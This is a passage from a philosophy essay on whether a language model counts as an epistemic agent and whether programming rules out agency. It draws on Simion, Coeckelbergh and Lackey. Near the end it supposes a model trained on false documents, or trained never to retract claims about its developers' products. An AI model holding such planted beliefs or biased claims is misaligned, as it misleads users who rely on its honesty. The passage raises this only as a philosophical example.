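| Judgment grounded in ethical commitment | No | Nothing it did shows such a commitment |
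| Understanding | Undecided | Explaining why the formula fails would be good evidence, but not everyone would accept it |
| Accountability | No | Nobody can hold the model itself answerable |
| Active role in producing knowledge | Yes | It produced, tested and corrected a shared claim |

The model best meets the conditions that concern its behavior. More tests could settle whether it responds to evidence and whether its new rule changes its later work. They are less likely to settle whether it has the concept of error or makes assertions, because people disagree about what would count as evidence for either. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Cappelen and Dever would probably change several undecided entries to "yes", and Davidson would want to know much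 more about the model first.

Accountability is different because it depends partly on what other people do. When a scientist publishes a false result, colleagues can ask her to explain it and may stop trusting her work. A group could keep a record of the model's mistakes and stop using it, but people also do this with unreliable instruments.

### Does being programmed rule out agency?

The developers gave the model its tendency to withdraw a claim when it finds a counterexample, so a retraction may seem to be theirs rather than the model's.

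But people don't choose their starting beliefs either, or the ways of reasoning they first use to revise them. Coeckelbergh borrows an example about Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that people with her skin colour were superior. She later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this. Her upbringing gave her the belief and probably her respect for scientific evidence too, but if she gives up the belief because it lacks evidence, we would normally count that as an exercise of her epistemic agency. If getting one's ways of reasoning from an outside source ruled out agency, Claire would not be an agent.

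Simion similarly argues that a state's ongoing character matters, not only how it began. Someone may be sitting in an odd position only because she happened to land on the chair that way, but her sitting there can still be an exercise of her agency. By the same reasoning, the model's programming does not settle the question. It matters more whether the model keeps a claim because of the evidence and would give it up if the evidence changed.

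Training still differs from upbringing. Developers can choose a machine's starting point much more precisely than parents can choose a child's, and can change it whenever they like. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an action be the agent's own, and someone could argue that a process the developers can replace at any time belongs to the developers. Simion sets this condition aside. The condition might well count against machines, but not simply because somebody programmed them, since a person whose captors could rewrite her memories every night would have the same problem.

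What the programming does also matters. Jennifer Lackey, whose work on false confessions Simion discusses, distinguishes interrogators who deceive a suspect with false evidence from those who wear her down until evidence no longer matters to her. On Simion's account, the deceived suspect is still exercising her epistemic agency, because she is using her capacity to respond to evidence, even though the evidence is false. A model trained on false documents may be in a similar position. If its developers had instead trained it never to withdraw a claim about their own products, its claims about those products would be more like the worn-down suspect's confession, even if it still tested its claims about primes properly.
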